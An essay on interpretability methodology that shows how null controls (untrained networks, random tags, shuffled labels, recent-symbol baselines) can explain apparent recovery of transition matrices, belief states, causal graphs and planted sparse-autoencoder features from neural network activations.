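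The accuracy figures also test only whether the network needs the core to know the current symbol. They do not test knowledge of the forward step, which makes up the rest of the transition matrix. The best possible accuracy on this chain is 75%, and a predictor reaches it by always repeating the current symbol. A predictor using the backward, directionless or blurred chain would reach it too, since staying put is the most likely move in each. The networks very likely did learn the forward step, because they were trained to predict the next symbol and would have a higher loss without it. Repeating the deletions and measuring loss instead of accuracy would check whether that knowledge depends on the core.

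### An operator that needs no network

This leaves the eigenvalues as the main evidence about dynamics. But the same eigenvalues would appear without any network at all.

Assign each of the four symbols an arbitrary point in space: (1, 0, 0) for symbol 1, (0, 1, 0) for symbol 2, (0, 0, 1) for symbol 3 and (0, 0, 0) for symbol 4. Now replace every symbol in a long sequence with its point, and fit a matrix that predicts each point from the previous one. After symbol 4, the next point is on average 0.75 × (0, 0, 0) + 0.25 × (1, 0, 0) = (0.25, 0, 0), which gives the intercept. After symbol 1 the average is (0.75, 0.25, 0), and subtracting the intercept leaves (0.5, 0.25, 0) as the first column of A. Treating symbols 2 and 3 in the same way gives

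| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Row 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0.75 + 0.25i, 0.75 − 0.25i and 0.5, exactly those of the chain. Any four points that do not lie in one plane would give the same eigenvalues, because choosing different points only changes the coordinates, and eigenvalues do not depend on coordinates.

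The general result comes from the study of dynamical systems, where researchers often fit such matrices to data. *Koopman-based spectral clustering of directed and time-evolving graphs* (2022) contains a proof for the simplest encoding, which has one coordinate per state, equal to 1 when the process is in that state and 0 otherwise. With this encoding, the least-squares estimate for states i and j is the number of moves from i to j divided by the number of visits to i. With enough data, these estimates converge to the transition matrix.

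Subtracting the mean removes the eigenvalue 1. *Data-driven model reduction and transfer operator approximation* (2017) explains this for reversible processes, which look the same forwards and backwards in time. The ring is not reversible, but the conclusion still holds because, in a stationary process, a quantity with zero average still has zero average one step later, so the constant part does not return.

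The other findings are also what one would expect if each core encodes the current symbol and nothing more. Four points with their mean removed span three dimensions, which is the size of the cores. Any two such encodings are related by an invertible linear map, so their canonical correlations are all 1. Schiffman reports that A achieved over 98% of the R² of an ideal predictor that knows the chain. The ideal R² on this chain is 0.5, and the arbitrary points above attain it.

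Schiffman used untrained networks as a control in a follow-up with twelve trained transformers. Random three-dimensional subspaces had canonical correlations of 0.89, 0.65 and 0.16 across networks, and cores extracted from untrained networks had 0.90, 0.79 and 0.45. Only the third value clearly separates these controls from trained cores, which reach 0.95 there, so averaging all three values understates the difference. Schiffman also reports that trained cores recovered the chain's eigenvalues and the controls did not. However, principal component analysis on the trained networks recovered the eigenvalues equally well.

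This result is consistent with the argument because an untrained transformer does not cleanly encode the current symbol. Its attention mixes in an average of earlier symbols, and three dimensions taken from that mixture may not separate the four symbols. The control shows that training isolated the current symbol in a few directions that drive the output. This is a finding about the networks, but a weaker one than showing that they contain a copy of the transition law. The relevant control for that larger claim is a lookup table that assigns each symbol a fixed random vector, which Schiffman does not list. The algebra shows that this table would yield the chain's exact eigenvalues.

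The equation z_{t+1} ≈ Az_t also calls for caution, because in a one-layer transformer one activation does not produce the next. The network computes both from the input symbols, and the output of its only layer at one position never feeds into the next position, so the inputs account for all of the apparent dynamics. Neuroscientists have a similar difficulty with brain recordings. *BRAID* (2025) introduces a model that separates a neural population's own dynamics from the effects of measured inputs, because researchers often treat such populations as though they had no inputs. *InputDSA* points out that two systems with similar internal dynamics can look different when different inputs drive them.

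A researcher could test this by running the trained network, with its weights frozen, on sequences from another chain. If the new chain stays put with probability 0.5 and steps forward otherwise, its eigenvalues other than 1 are 0.5 ± 0.5i and 0. If the fitted eigenvalues move to these values, they come from the data. A simpler way to find the transition law the network has learned is to read its predicted probabilities after each of the four symbols. These form a 4 × 4 matrix that depends on the weights, and the researcher can compare it with the true matrix using the scores above.

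The agreement among the three networks does not help with this question. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge, 2026) studies models that report when one variable changes the effect of another. The paper treats disagreement between two independently trained models as strong evidence against a reported interaction, and agreement as support but not proof, because both models can be wrong in the same way. Agreement is especially weak evidence when the data and the fitting procedure would produce the same result for any reasonable encoding.

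Fitted operators are more informative when a network has to compute the encoded variable. Schiffman also trained three networks to add two numbers modulo 53, a task where the sum does not appear in the input. He fitted a matrix to how activations change when the sum increases by 1. Early in training, the matrix's eigenvalues were scattered inside the unit circle. They moved onto the circle, as a rotation requires, at the same time as accuracy on new examples jumped. The earlier checkpoints serve as a control. But the three networks used different sets of rotations, so equally good solutions can have different spectra.

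In another experiment, Schiffman gave six pretrained language models sentences that name two people, repeat one of the names, and leave the model to supply the other. Schiffman fitted a matrix to predict the activations at the end of the sentence from those at the repeated name, then replaced the activations at the repeated name without changing the text. The matrix, fitted without any replacements, predicted 61% to 87% of the resulting change at the end of the sentence. A matrix fitted to shuffled pairs predicted almost none. Because the text stayed the same, its statistics cannot explain the accuracy of the first matrix's predictions.

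### Attention as a causal graph

Attention weights suit comparison with a true matrix because each weight belongs to a pair of positions. For one family of processes, we know from theory what the weights should be.

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, generate sequences from a fixed hidden graph in which each position has at most one *parent* among the earlier positions. The symbol at each position depends on the parent's symbol, or is drawn independently if the position has no parent (a root). All sequences share the same graph, but each has a new random transition matrix. To predict the final symbol, the network has to estimate that matrix from the sequence itself, which requires identifying the parent–child pairs.

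Nichani and colleagues prove that gradient descent on a simplified two-layer transformer stores the graph in the first attention layer. After training, each position with a parent places all but a fraction of order 1/T of its attention on that parent, where T is the sequence length.

The proof uses mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The gradient increases the attention between two positions roughly in line with their χ² mutual information, a version of this measure. A position's parent always reveals more about it than any other earlier position does, because information from elsewhere in the tree has to pass through the parent. For example, if the four-state ring links each parent to its child, the χ² mutual information is 1.5 between parent and child, but only 0.84 between grandparent and grandchild or between two siblings. Attention to the parent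 therefore grows fastest and remains the largest until it takes nearly all the weight.

Even in this ideal case, the theoretically perfect attention matrix differs slightly from the graph's matrix. The attention weights in each row must sum to 1, so a root, which has no parent to attend to, spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier positions. In one six-position example graph, position 1 is the parent of positions 2 and 3, position 2 is the parent of position 4, position 3 is the parent of position 5, and position 6 is a root. Across the 21 entries where attention is possible, the perfect attention matrix has a correlation of only 0.85 with the graph's matrix. Most of the shortfall comes from position 1, a root that can attend only to itself. A researcher who did not know the theory might mistake this shortfall for imperfect learning. The correlation is exactly 1 when the comparison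 includes only the rows of positions that have a parent.

The theorem covers a model in which most weights stay fixed and training proceeds in two separate stages. Nichani and colleagues also trained full attention-only transformers in the ordinary way and found the same pattern of weights for several graphs. When each position had several parents, a separate attention head learned to attend to each parent, but the researchers observed this without proving it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, prove that training converges to the graph when there are several parents. They had to replace next-symbol prediction with a special training objective, because otherwise several heads can learn to attend to the same parent. Their proof therefore doesn't cover language models, which learn by predicting the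 next token.

Attention follows statistical dependence, and in these trees the strongest dependence happens to be the causal link. The method should fail when it is not. For example, if position 1 in the six-position graph were missing from the data, position 2 would be the earlier position with the most information about position 3. Attention would then go to position 2, although neither position influences the other.

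### Attention between genes

Biologists face this problem with real data when they interpret models such as scGPT and Geneformer, which learn from measurements of gene activity in millions of individual cells. Some researchers take the attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other, but genes that are active in the same cells may instead be responding to a common cause.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested this reading with simulated and real cells. The simulation generated gene activity from a known network and added realistic noise. The correlation between attention-based scores and the true network fell from 0.85 with 200 cells to 0.62 with 2,000. Kendiukhov attributes the fall to the mixing of different kinds of cell. If a link is active in only some cells, averaging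 over all cells lowers its score.

Diluting every link by the same factor would leave the correlation unchanged, as it does for the blurred chain. The correlation can fall only if some links weaken more than others, or if noise does not shrink with the signal. The number of cells may not itself cause the decline either. In another of Kendiukhov's simulations, which held the mix of 15 cell types fixed, pooled scores recovered the true links better with more cells. Kendiukhov also acknowledges that the generator builds in the study's theoretical assumptions, so the simulated decline shows that the theory is self-consistent but provides little independent support for it.

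The choice of score can reverse the conclusion. Kendiukhov took scGPT's attention matrices for real kidney cells, kept the 100 strongest links for each gene, and compared them with a database of known regulatory links. F1 combines the share of selected links that are correct with the share of correct links that are selected. When the number of cells increased from 200 to 1,000, F1 fell in all nine runs, but AUROC on the same matrices rose from 0.86 to 0.93. The database had only 51 links among about 3.7 million candidate pairs, so F1 was close to zero throughout and depended on a few correct links, while AUROC reflected the ranking of all pairs.

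On real brain tissue, attention in both models correlated at 0.31 to 0.42 with co-expression, the tendency of two genes to be active together. Its correlation with known regulatory links from a database was between −0.01 and 0.02. These figures support the interpretation that attention follows dependence instead of causation, but the database is a weaker reference than a simulated network because it contains only a fraction of the real links. In a test with many other cells, attention in a late layer of Geneformer picked out known links with an AUROC of 0.66, which fell to 0.54 after Kendiukhov removed what simple properties of the individual genes could explain. In a separate analysis in the study, late layers kept 97% of their signal after a similar correction, so the amount of signal removed depends on the procedure.

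Two matrices can agree because of properties of single items, even when the learned matrix contains no information about specific pairs. For example, some genes regulate many others, and a method that gives those genes high scores in every pair will match the true network fairly well. A permutation test that shuffles the gene labels does not detect this, because shuffling also moves the well-connected genes. Kendiukhov therefore compared the scores with random networks in which every gene keeps its number of links. In one analysis of correlation-based scores, the AUROC was 0.76 for the true network and 0.69 for the random networks, so only 0.07 of the 0.26 above chance (0.5) reflected which gene was linked to which.

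The same weakness appeared when Kendiukhov used the matrices to predict which genes change their activity after an experimenter suppresses another gene. Attention and ordinary correlation both reached an AUROC of 0.70. The variance of each gene's activity, which is the same whichever gene is suppressed, reached 0.88. Adding attention to a predictor based on such single-gene properties lowered its AUROC by 0.0004.

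## How much agreement appears when nothing was learned

Kendiukhov's tests on gene activity showed that a good score can come from sources other than learning. A *null control* measures the score those sources produce. The researcher repeats the whole analysis in a setting where the network could not have learned the structure in question, then compares the real score with that result instead of with zero.

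### A random tag for every word

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced such a control for probes. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A probe has its own weights and learns from many labelled examples, so its accuracy may reflect what it has memorised rather than anything in ELMo. To measure this, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurs, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. ELMo cannot have learned the random tags, so a probe has to memorise which tag goes with each word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

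| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on real tags, but the large one can memorise almost any list of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes.

Hewitt and Liang also ran the linear probe on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors as input. The probe tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the second layer. Accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Their explanation is that a probe on the untrained network identifies individual words and memorises their usual tags.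 Words are harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe there must rely on something else.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode random tags. A probe that works through prompts scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real ones. Judged by this gap, its selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper suggested otherwise. The objection is reasonable because a random tag is a fixed function of the word, and the activations contain the word. Selectivity therefore depends both on how much a probe can memorise and on how easily it can recognise words.

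### What each control rules out

For a process with hidden states, four controls cover the most likely false explanations.

| Control | What it keeps | What a clear margin over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations, and how often each label occurs | The method finds the structure whatever the labels |
| Random states | Only the number of states | A method without information scores as well |
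| Untrained network of the same design | The inputs and the architecture | The architecture merely passes the input along |
| Recent symbols, without a network | The last few symbols | A short memory of the input is enough |

The first two controls are easy to beat, since any dependence of the activations on the input is enough. The shuffled beliefs in the Mess3 experiment are an example of the first, and the noise floor of MCC is an example of the second.

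*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that outperforming a model with random weights can be much harder than outperforming guesswork. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. In one test, linear probes were trained to detect whether a film review was positive, using activations from the language model BERT. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but their results at each layer were not statistically distinguishable from those of probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

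Researchers can also randomise only part of a network. In another test from the same paper, probes on the small language model Pythia-160m predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The control kept the trained word vectors and randomised everything after them. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, so training them had added some geographic information, but most of that information was already in the word vectors.

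A null has to disturb something the method depends on. The paper also lists random rotations of the activations as a null, but linear regression and clustering by distance give the same results after a rotation. That null is informative only for methods that examine individual units.

A comparison needs several untrained networks, because random networks differ. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which tests models of brain recordings, two random initialisations of the same design differed by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 in the worst case. *The Dead Salmons* uses this spread for a significance test. If k of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1). The lowest possible p-value is therefore about 0.17 with five random networks and 0.048 with 20. Adding more random networks takes little compute because they need no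 training.

A random network also differs from a trained one in many ways. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measure how well a layer's input can be reconstructed from its output, and treat the trained network's R² minus the random network's R² as the contribution of learning. To find what causes the difference, they copy one property of the trained weights at a time onto random ones.

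A stricter control is a network that has learned nearly the same process. Jerpelea trained the main model on text generated by a hidden chain that moved around a ring of eight states, and a control model on text in which the states lasted just as long but the chain could jump to any other state. A probe for the ideal belief reached an R² of 0.49 in the main model and 0.41 in the control. Only the difference of 0.08 can reflect what the main model learned about the ring. The two models scored the same on the part of each document before the first switch between states, where having learned the ring doesn't help.

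Jerpelea also avoided a false discovery. Just after a switch, activations still reflect the previous state, which is always a neighbour on the ring, and this alone pulls the average activations of neighbouring states together. The eight averages initially formed a ring in the correct order, but the ring disappeared from the two main directions of variance once he used only the text before the first switch. A weaker ring remained, in that a circle fitted with the states in their true order explained 38% of the variance among the averages, more than with any of the other 2,519 ways to arrange eight states on a ring. The true order did not stand out in this way in either control model.

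### Four controls for one transition matrix

Abdullah X ran all four basic controls in the current version of *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, which replaces the figures from an exploratory version. The scores are again average KL divergences, in nats, between the rows of the true transition matrix and the rows recovered by clustering, so lower is better.

| Source of the recovered matrix | Easy | Medium | Hard |
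|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Last four symbols | 1.032 | 0.964 | 0.779 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random states | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

A matrix with 0.25 in every entry scores 0.367, which explains why random states score about 0.36 throughout. The best matrix with four identical rows, which describes a process without memory, scores 0.304. The clusters therefore reflect some transition structure in the easy and medium versions, with or without training, but none in the hard version.

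Training made no reliable difference to the score in the easy version (p = 0.32). In the medium version it improved the score in all five runs, by 0.049 on average (p = 0.009), and Abdullah X calls this the clearest result specific to training.

The scores for the last four symbols are far worse than random mostly because the control encodes the symbols poorly, not because they lack information. It represents each history as 24 ones and zeros, one for each possible symbol in each of four positions, then clusters these vectors. The clusters probably group histories by whether a particular symbol is in a particular position. As the sequence advances, that symbol moves to the next position, so some transitions between clusters are almost certain and others almost impossible. KL divergence is large when the estimated probability of a transition that does happen is near zero.

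A simpler baseline, which the study does not include, gives a very different result. Number the symbols 1 to 6 and name the state after the latest symbol alone. In the easy version, symbols 1 and 2 stand for state 1, symbol 3 for state 2, symbol 4 for state 3, and symbols 5 and 6 for state 4. The published probabilities determine the matrix that long sequences would then give:

| State | True: to states 1, 2, 3, 4 | Counted from the latest symbol |
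|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10, 0 | 0.51, 0.21, 0.16, 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.10, 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.16, 0.46, 0.20, 0.17 |
| 3 | 0, 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.09, 0.21, 0.49, 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.20, 0.26, 0.33, 0.21 |

Its score is about 0.10, slightly better than the trained networks' score. In the medium version, two reasonable groupings of the symbols score about 0.17 and 0.19, also better than the trained networks' 0.221. These groupings use knowledge of which symbols each state favours, but no network and no memory beyond one symbol.

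Another of Abdullah X's measurements suggests that the clusters in the easy version reflect little more than the latest symbol. He calculated how much knowing the current cluster helps predict the next one, and found that it reduces the average surprise from 1.371 to 1.266 nats. Labels based on the latest symbol give nearly the same drop, from 1.366 to 1.265. The true hidden states would give a much larger drop, from about 1.28 to 0.96.

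The untrained networks' strong performance is therefore unsurprising. A transformer's residual stream starts with a vector for the latest symbol, and random weights do not erase it. In the medium version, training may only have grouped the symbols to match the states better. The transition scores do not show whether the networks learned how the hidden states follow one another.

### Why an ideal observer would miss the true matrix

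Even a network that tracked beliefs perfectly would not score zero, because the method counts moves between guessed states rather than true ones. When the network predicts a symbol, it has seen only the earlier symbols. An ideal observer in that position guesses the current state correctly 56% of the time in the easy version, so 44% of the counted moves start from a wrong guess. These errors mix the rows of the matrix, which lowers the probability of staying in state 1 from 0.70 to 0.51 in the table above.

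The process moves to state 4 with probability 0, 0.10, 0.10 or 0.25, depending on the previous state, so an observer who has not yet seen the current symbol never gives state 4 a probability above 0.25. Some other state is always at least as likely, so an observer who always names the most likely state never names state 4, except in a tie, and state 4 is missing from the counts. This is hard to see after clustering, which returns four clusters whatever the data, because one of them is always matched to state 4. With names based on the latest symbol, when the name is "state 4", the process is in state 4 only 15% of the time and 41% of the time it is in state 3.

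A fairer target would be the matrix produced by clustering the ideal observer's beliefs in the same way. A low score would then mean that the network's clusters behave like those of a perfect predictor. Alternatively, a researcher could fit a hidden Markov model to the cluster labels, treating the labels as noisy evidence about the states rather than as the states themselves.

### Beliefs that an untrained network already contains

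Abdullah X also fitted linear probes for the belief state. They reached an R² of 0.925, 0.849 and 0.777 in the easy, medium and hard versions. In KL divergence from the exact belief, the controls did about as well or better:

| Version | Trained | Untrained | Last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 0.00294 | 0.00293 | 0.00040 |

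A linear regression on the last four symbols works well in the hard version because each symbol carries little evidence. The exact belief is then close to a sum of small, separate shifts, one per symbol, which such a regression can compute. Older symbols also matter little, because the slowest-decaying trace of the chain's past shrinks to about 17% after four steps.

The networks may still have learned something in training. An untrained network may contain everything a probe needs to compute the belief, but its predictions don't depend on that information. The trained networks predicted nearly as well as possible, so at least in the easy version, training must have made their output depend on it. However, an R² of 0.925 is not evidence of that change.

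### Swaps and forced states

Two interventions test whether the clusters affect the network's output. In one, a swap, Abdullah X replaced the activation for one input with an activation from another and measured how much the prediction changed.

| Version | Donor from the same cluster | Donor from a different cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.009 | 0.236 |
| Medium | 0.007 | 0.080 |
| Hard | 0.001 | 0.003 |

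The gap between the columns is large in the easy version, smaller in the medium one and tiny in the hard one, though it has the same sign in all five hard runs.

The swap acts on resid_post_1, which is the residual stream after the second and last layer if the numbering starts at zero, as is usual. Only the step that converts activations into predictions comes afterwards, so a swap there replaces one input's prediction with another's. The result then shows that inputs in the same cluster lead to similar predictions, which would also happen if the clusters grouped inputs by their latest symbol. It does not show that the network updates a state from one step to the next.

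State forcing replaces an activation with the average of a chosen cluster and compares the output with the symbol probabilities of the matching state. In the easy version, using the right cluster lowered the KL divergence from 0.785 to 0.323, and using a wrong one raised it to 0.938. In the medium version, the right cluster lowered it from 0.385 to 0.188, and a wrong one raised it slightly, to 0.394.

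The network could hardly have matched the target exactly, because the target treats the current state as known and the network can never determine that state before it receives the symbol. Even an observer who knew the previous state was state 1 would be 0.18 nats from the target for state 1.

The hard version shows why forcing a wrong cluster is the control that matters. Forcing the right cluster lowered the divergence from 0.0393 to 0.0223, and forcing a wrong cluster lowered it almost as much, to 0.0228. Any average was closer to the target than the original activation, regardless of which state it supposedly represented.

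### How far to trust the study

Abdullah X repeated the test with a second transition matrix, in which the process stays in its current state with probability 0.58 and otherwise usually moves one place forward around a cycle. The scores again got worse as the symbols revealed less, from 0.158 in the easy version to 0.324 and then 0.466 in the hard version, which was worse than the 0.408 for random states. He reports no untrained control for this matrix, so the good score in the easy version may again not be a result of training.

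The sparse autoencoder did not help in the easy, medium or hard version, and it scored 0.416 in the hard one.

There were only five runs, although the medium result is in the same direction in all of them. The method was also given the correct number of states, four, and used the true labels to match clusters to states. The trained and untrained networks went through the same steps, so this doesn't favour the trained ones, but it makes the method look more capable than it would be on data with unknown states. One author did the work, and he added the untrained and four-symbol controls to the transition test after the main results. These controls weakened his original interpretation, so he is unlikely to have chosen them to support it.

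The short training is a bigger concern. With 1,200 sequences in batches of 256 and at most 30 passes over the data, no network in the main test received more than about 150 updates, and training stopped as soon as the loss came within 0.02 nats of the ideal. These networks had little time to develop an internal structure much different from the one they started with.

### What this means for belief geometry

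The untrained result raises doubts about the earlier finding that transformers represent belief states. Shai and colleagues compared checkpoints from throughout training and saw the fractal appear gradually, so they concluded that it was not a trivial consequence of the architecture or the initial weights. They did not report a separate score for untrained networks.

Part of the belief in Mess3 can certainly be recovered without training. The average belief over all histories ending in A is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and the averages for B and C have the same entries in a different order. These three averages have a variance of 0.40, while the total variance of the beliefs cannot exceed 0.67. The latest symbol therefore accounts for at least 60% of the variance, and an untrained transformer's activations retain that symbol. A regression on those activations should already place inputs near the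 correct corner of the triangle.

The checkpoints are, however, good evidence that training produced the fine structure inside the corners, because an early checkpoint is close to an untrained control and the error kept falling as training went on. Riechers and colleagues later ran the untrained control directly on Mess3, with the same settings, and found a poor fit.

These findings are compatible with Abdullah X's. On Bloch Walk, the root-mean-square error of the fit fell by more than 80% during training, so the squared error fell by at least 96%. A 96% reduction would raise an untrained network's R² from 0.85 to 0.994, so a fit can have a high R² before training and still improve substantially. The networks in the belief-geometry experiments also trained for a million steps or more, rather than 150. Mess3 has a longer memory too, with 52% of its dependence on the past remaining after four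 steps, compared with 17% in Abdullah X's chain. The last four symbols should therefore be a weaker substitute for the belief in Mess3.

Checkpoints cannot rule out that the networks learned a good summary of recent symbols instead of the full belief. Riechers and colleagues addressed this by showing that the activations do not fit the beliefs of a model that conditions on three symbols. A different comparison, which caused problems for Abdullah X's probes, measures how well recent symbols predict the *true* belief. Making this comparison for Mess3 and Bloch Walk would take one more regression, with the last few symbols as inputs instead of the activations.

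A score from an untrained network would be most useful for RRXOR, because its R² of 0.95 for distances between beliefs comes from the joined activations of all layers, which give the regression many more inputs than a single layer does. Shai and colleagues found that the regression error on RRXOR fell together with the prediction loss, so training clearly improved the fit, but the R² before training is unknown.

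## Recovering planted feature directions with sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without a network, on artificial activations that they build from chosen directions. The standard recipe, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write out in full, is

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N + b

Here a is the activation, each dᵢ is a direction of length 1 that stands for one feature, cᵢ is the strength of that feature in the sample, and b is a constant offset. In any one sample, most strengths are zero and the rest are positive. The experimenter draws the directions once, draws new strengths for every sample, and gives the SAE only a.

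There are usually more features than dimensions, an arrangement called *superposition*. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles, and the same activation can be written as several different combinations of them. For example, three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, sum to zero, so d₁ equals 2d₁ + d₂ + d₃. The only reason to prefer the shorter description is the assumption that few features are active at once.

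Sparsity can be enough to determine the feature directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) builds on a theorem from dictionary learning, which applies when no two different combinations of at most k features produce the same activation. Given sufficiently varied samples, any dictionary that meets the same condition and reconstructs the samples exactly with at most k active entries must have the true directions, up to order and scale. Non-Gaussian sources play the same role in independent component analysis.

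### Scoring directions and firings

An SAE consists of many units called *latents*. The encoder computes how strongly each latent fires, usually from one weighted sum of the activation's entries and a threshold. The decoder gives each latent j a direction wⱼ and sums these directions, weighted by the firing strengths. Researchers can therefore compare both the latents' directions and their firings with those of the planted features.

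For the directions they use a version of MCC. With L latents and N features,

MCC = (1/min(L, N)) × the largest possible sum of |cos(wⱼ, dᵢ)| over one-to-one pairings

Each latent's firings are scored with F1, treating the latent as a detector of its best-matching feature. Suppose the feature is active in 100 samples, the latent fires in 150, and both are active in 90. Precision is 90/150 = 0.60, recall is 90/100 = 0.90, and F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.90/(0.60 + 0.90) = 0.72. A latent can have exactly the right direction and still fire far too often, so its direction score and F1 can differ.

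MCC scores should be compared with chance, because random directions overlap heavily when there are few dimensions. Song and colleagues planted 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. A TopK SAE, which keeps only the k strongest latents for each input, scored 0.97. A standard SAE, which penalizes total latent activation, scored 0.63. Two random dictionaries of this size would score about 0.6, so the standard SAE recovered almost nothing. With SynthSAEBench's 16,384 features and 768 dimensions, chance is only about 0.15.

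### Good reconstruction without recovery

Nobody can compute these scores for a language model, so researchers have often relied on reconstruction instead. They reason that an SAE with few active latents can rebuild activations well only if its directions are right. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this reasoning with 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active per sample, and the SAEs matched this setup with 3,200 latents, 20 of them active per sample.

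They compared TopK with three other designs. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which must reconstruct the input on its own.

In the more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. When every feature was equally common, the three weaker designs explained about 67% of the variance, but BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 features at a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find the directions, and the failure lies with the other three designs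 or their training.

Skewed feature frequencies explain part of the gap between reconstruction and recovery. Under the published distribution, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. An SAE can therefore ignore the rarest half and still reconstruct almost as well.

In the version with equally common features, the explanation is that a large set of wrong directions can also reconstruct the activations, since the features don't differ in frequency. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given activation has a cosine of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting the activation's component along that direction removes 0.35², or 12%, of its squared length. If every later step did as well, 20 steps would leave 0.88²⁰, or about 8%. This is optimistic, because later steps have to use the same dictionary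 and an ordinary SAE chooses all its latents at once. Still, directions unrelated to the true features could easily explain 67% of the variance.

Reconstruction is even less informative if many of the SAE's latents can fire at once. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, planted 256 features in 64 dimensions and trained 200 standard SAEs. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet no SAE recovered all the features at a cosine of 0.95. In the ten settings tested, the median feature's best match averaged between 0.47 and 0.73, while a random dictionary would give about 0.34. Plascencia's reported densities imply that 75 to 123 latents fired at once, although only four to eight features were active. With more active latents than dimensions, an SAE can rebuild almost any activation from almost any directions. Longer training would probably not have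 helped, since doubling the training time in the best setting raised the median only from 0.727 to 0.729.

### Partly random autoencoders on real activations

Korznikov and colleagues then asked whether other measures of SAE quality would catch such a failure in a language model. They trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions whose parts they had fixed at random values. The best random version nearly matched the trained SAE on three measures:

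- interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), which is how well a language model predicts from a written description of a latent whether it fires;
- probing (0.69 against 0.72), which is how well the single best latent detects a concept such as sentiment;
- editing (0.73 against 0.72), which is how well swapping latents changes one fact about a subject and leaves others alone.

The best version was not the same for every measure, as their results for BatchTopK show:

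| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The version that matches the trained SAE at editing is less random than it sounds, because its directions can change as long as they keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values. A direction can stay within this limit and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a direction can learn a great deal within the limit. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a direction has practically no chance of reaching a given feature exactly, but this doesn't rule out a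 partial match. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell to 0.55.

Fixed directions did well at probing for a different reason. Probing uses only the firings, which come from the encoder, and the encoder was still trained. The relevant control is the random encoder, which scored 0.64, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The random encoder therefore achieved most, but not all, of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Across two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

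These experiments show that a high score on such measures is weak evidence that an SAE has found the correct directions, though trained SAEs may still learn more than random ones.

### A larger and less convenient world

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to go beyond the simple case of independent random features and include complications that researchers expect in language models. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active per sample. Common features fire up to several hundred times as often as rare ones, and some features tend to fire together. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. A feature in a tree can fire only if its parent does, as "dog" implies "animal", and cannot fire at the same time as its siblings. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because this is presumably also true of SAEs for language models.

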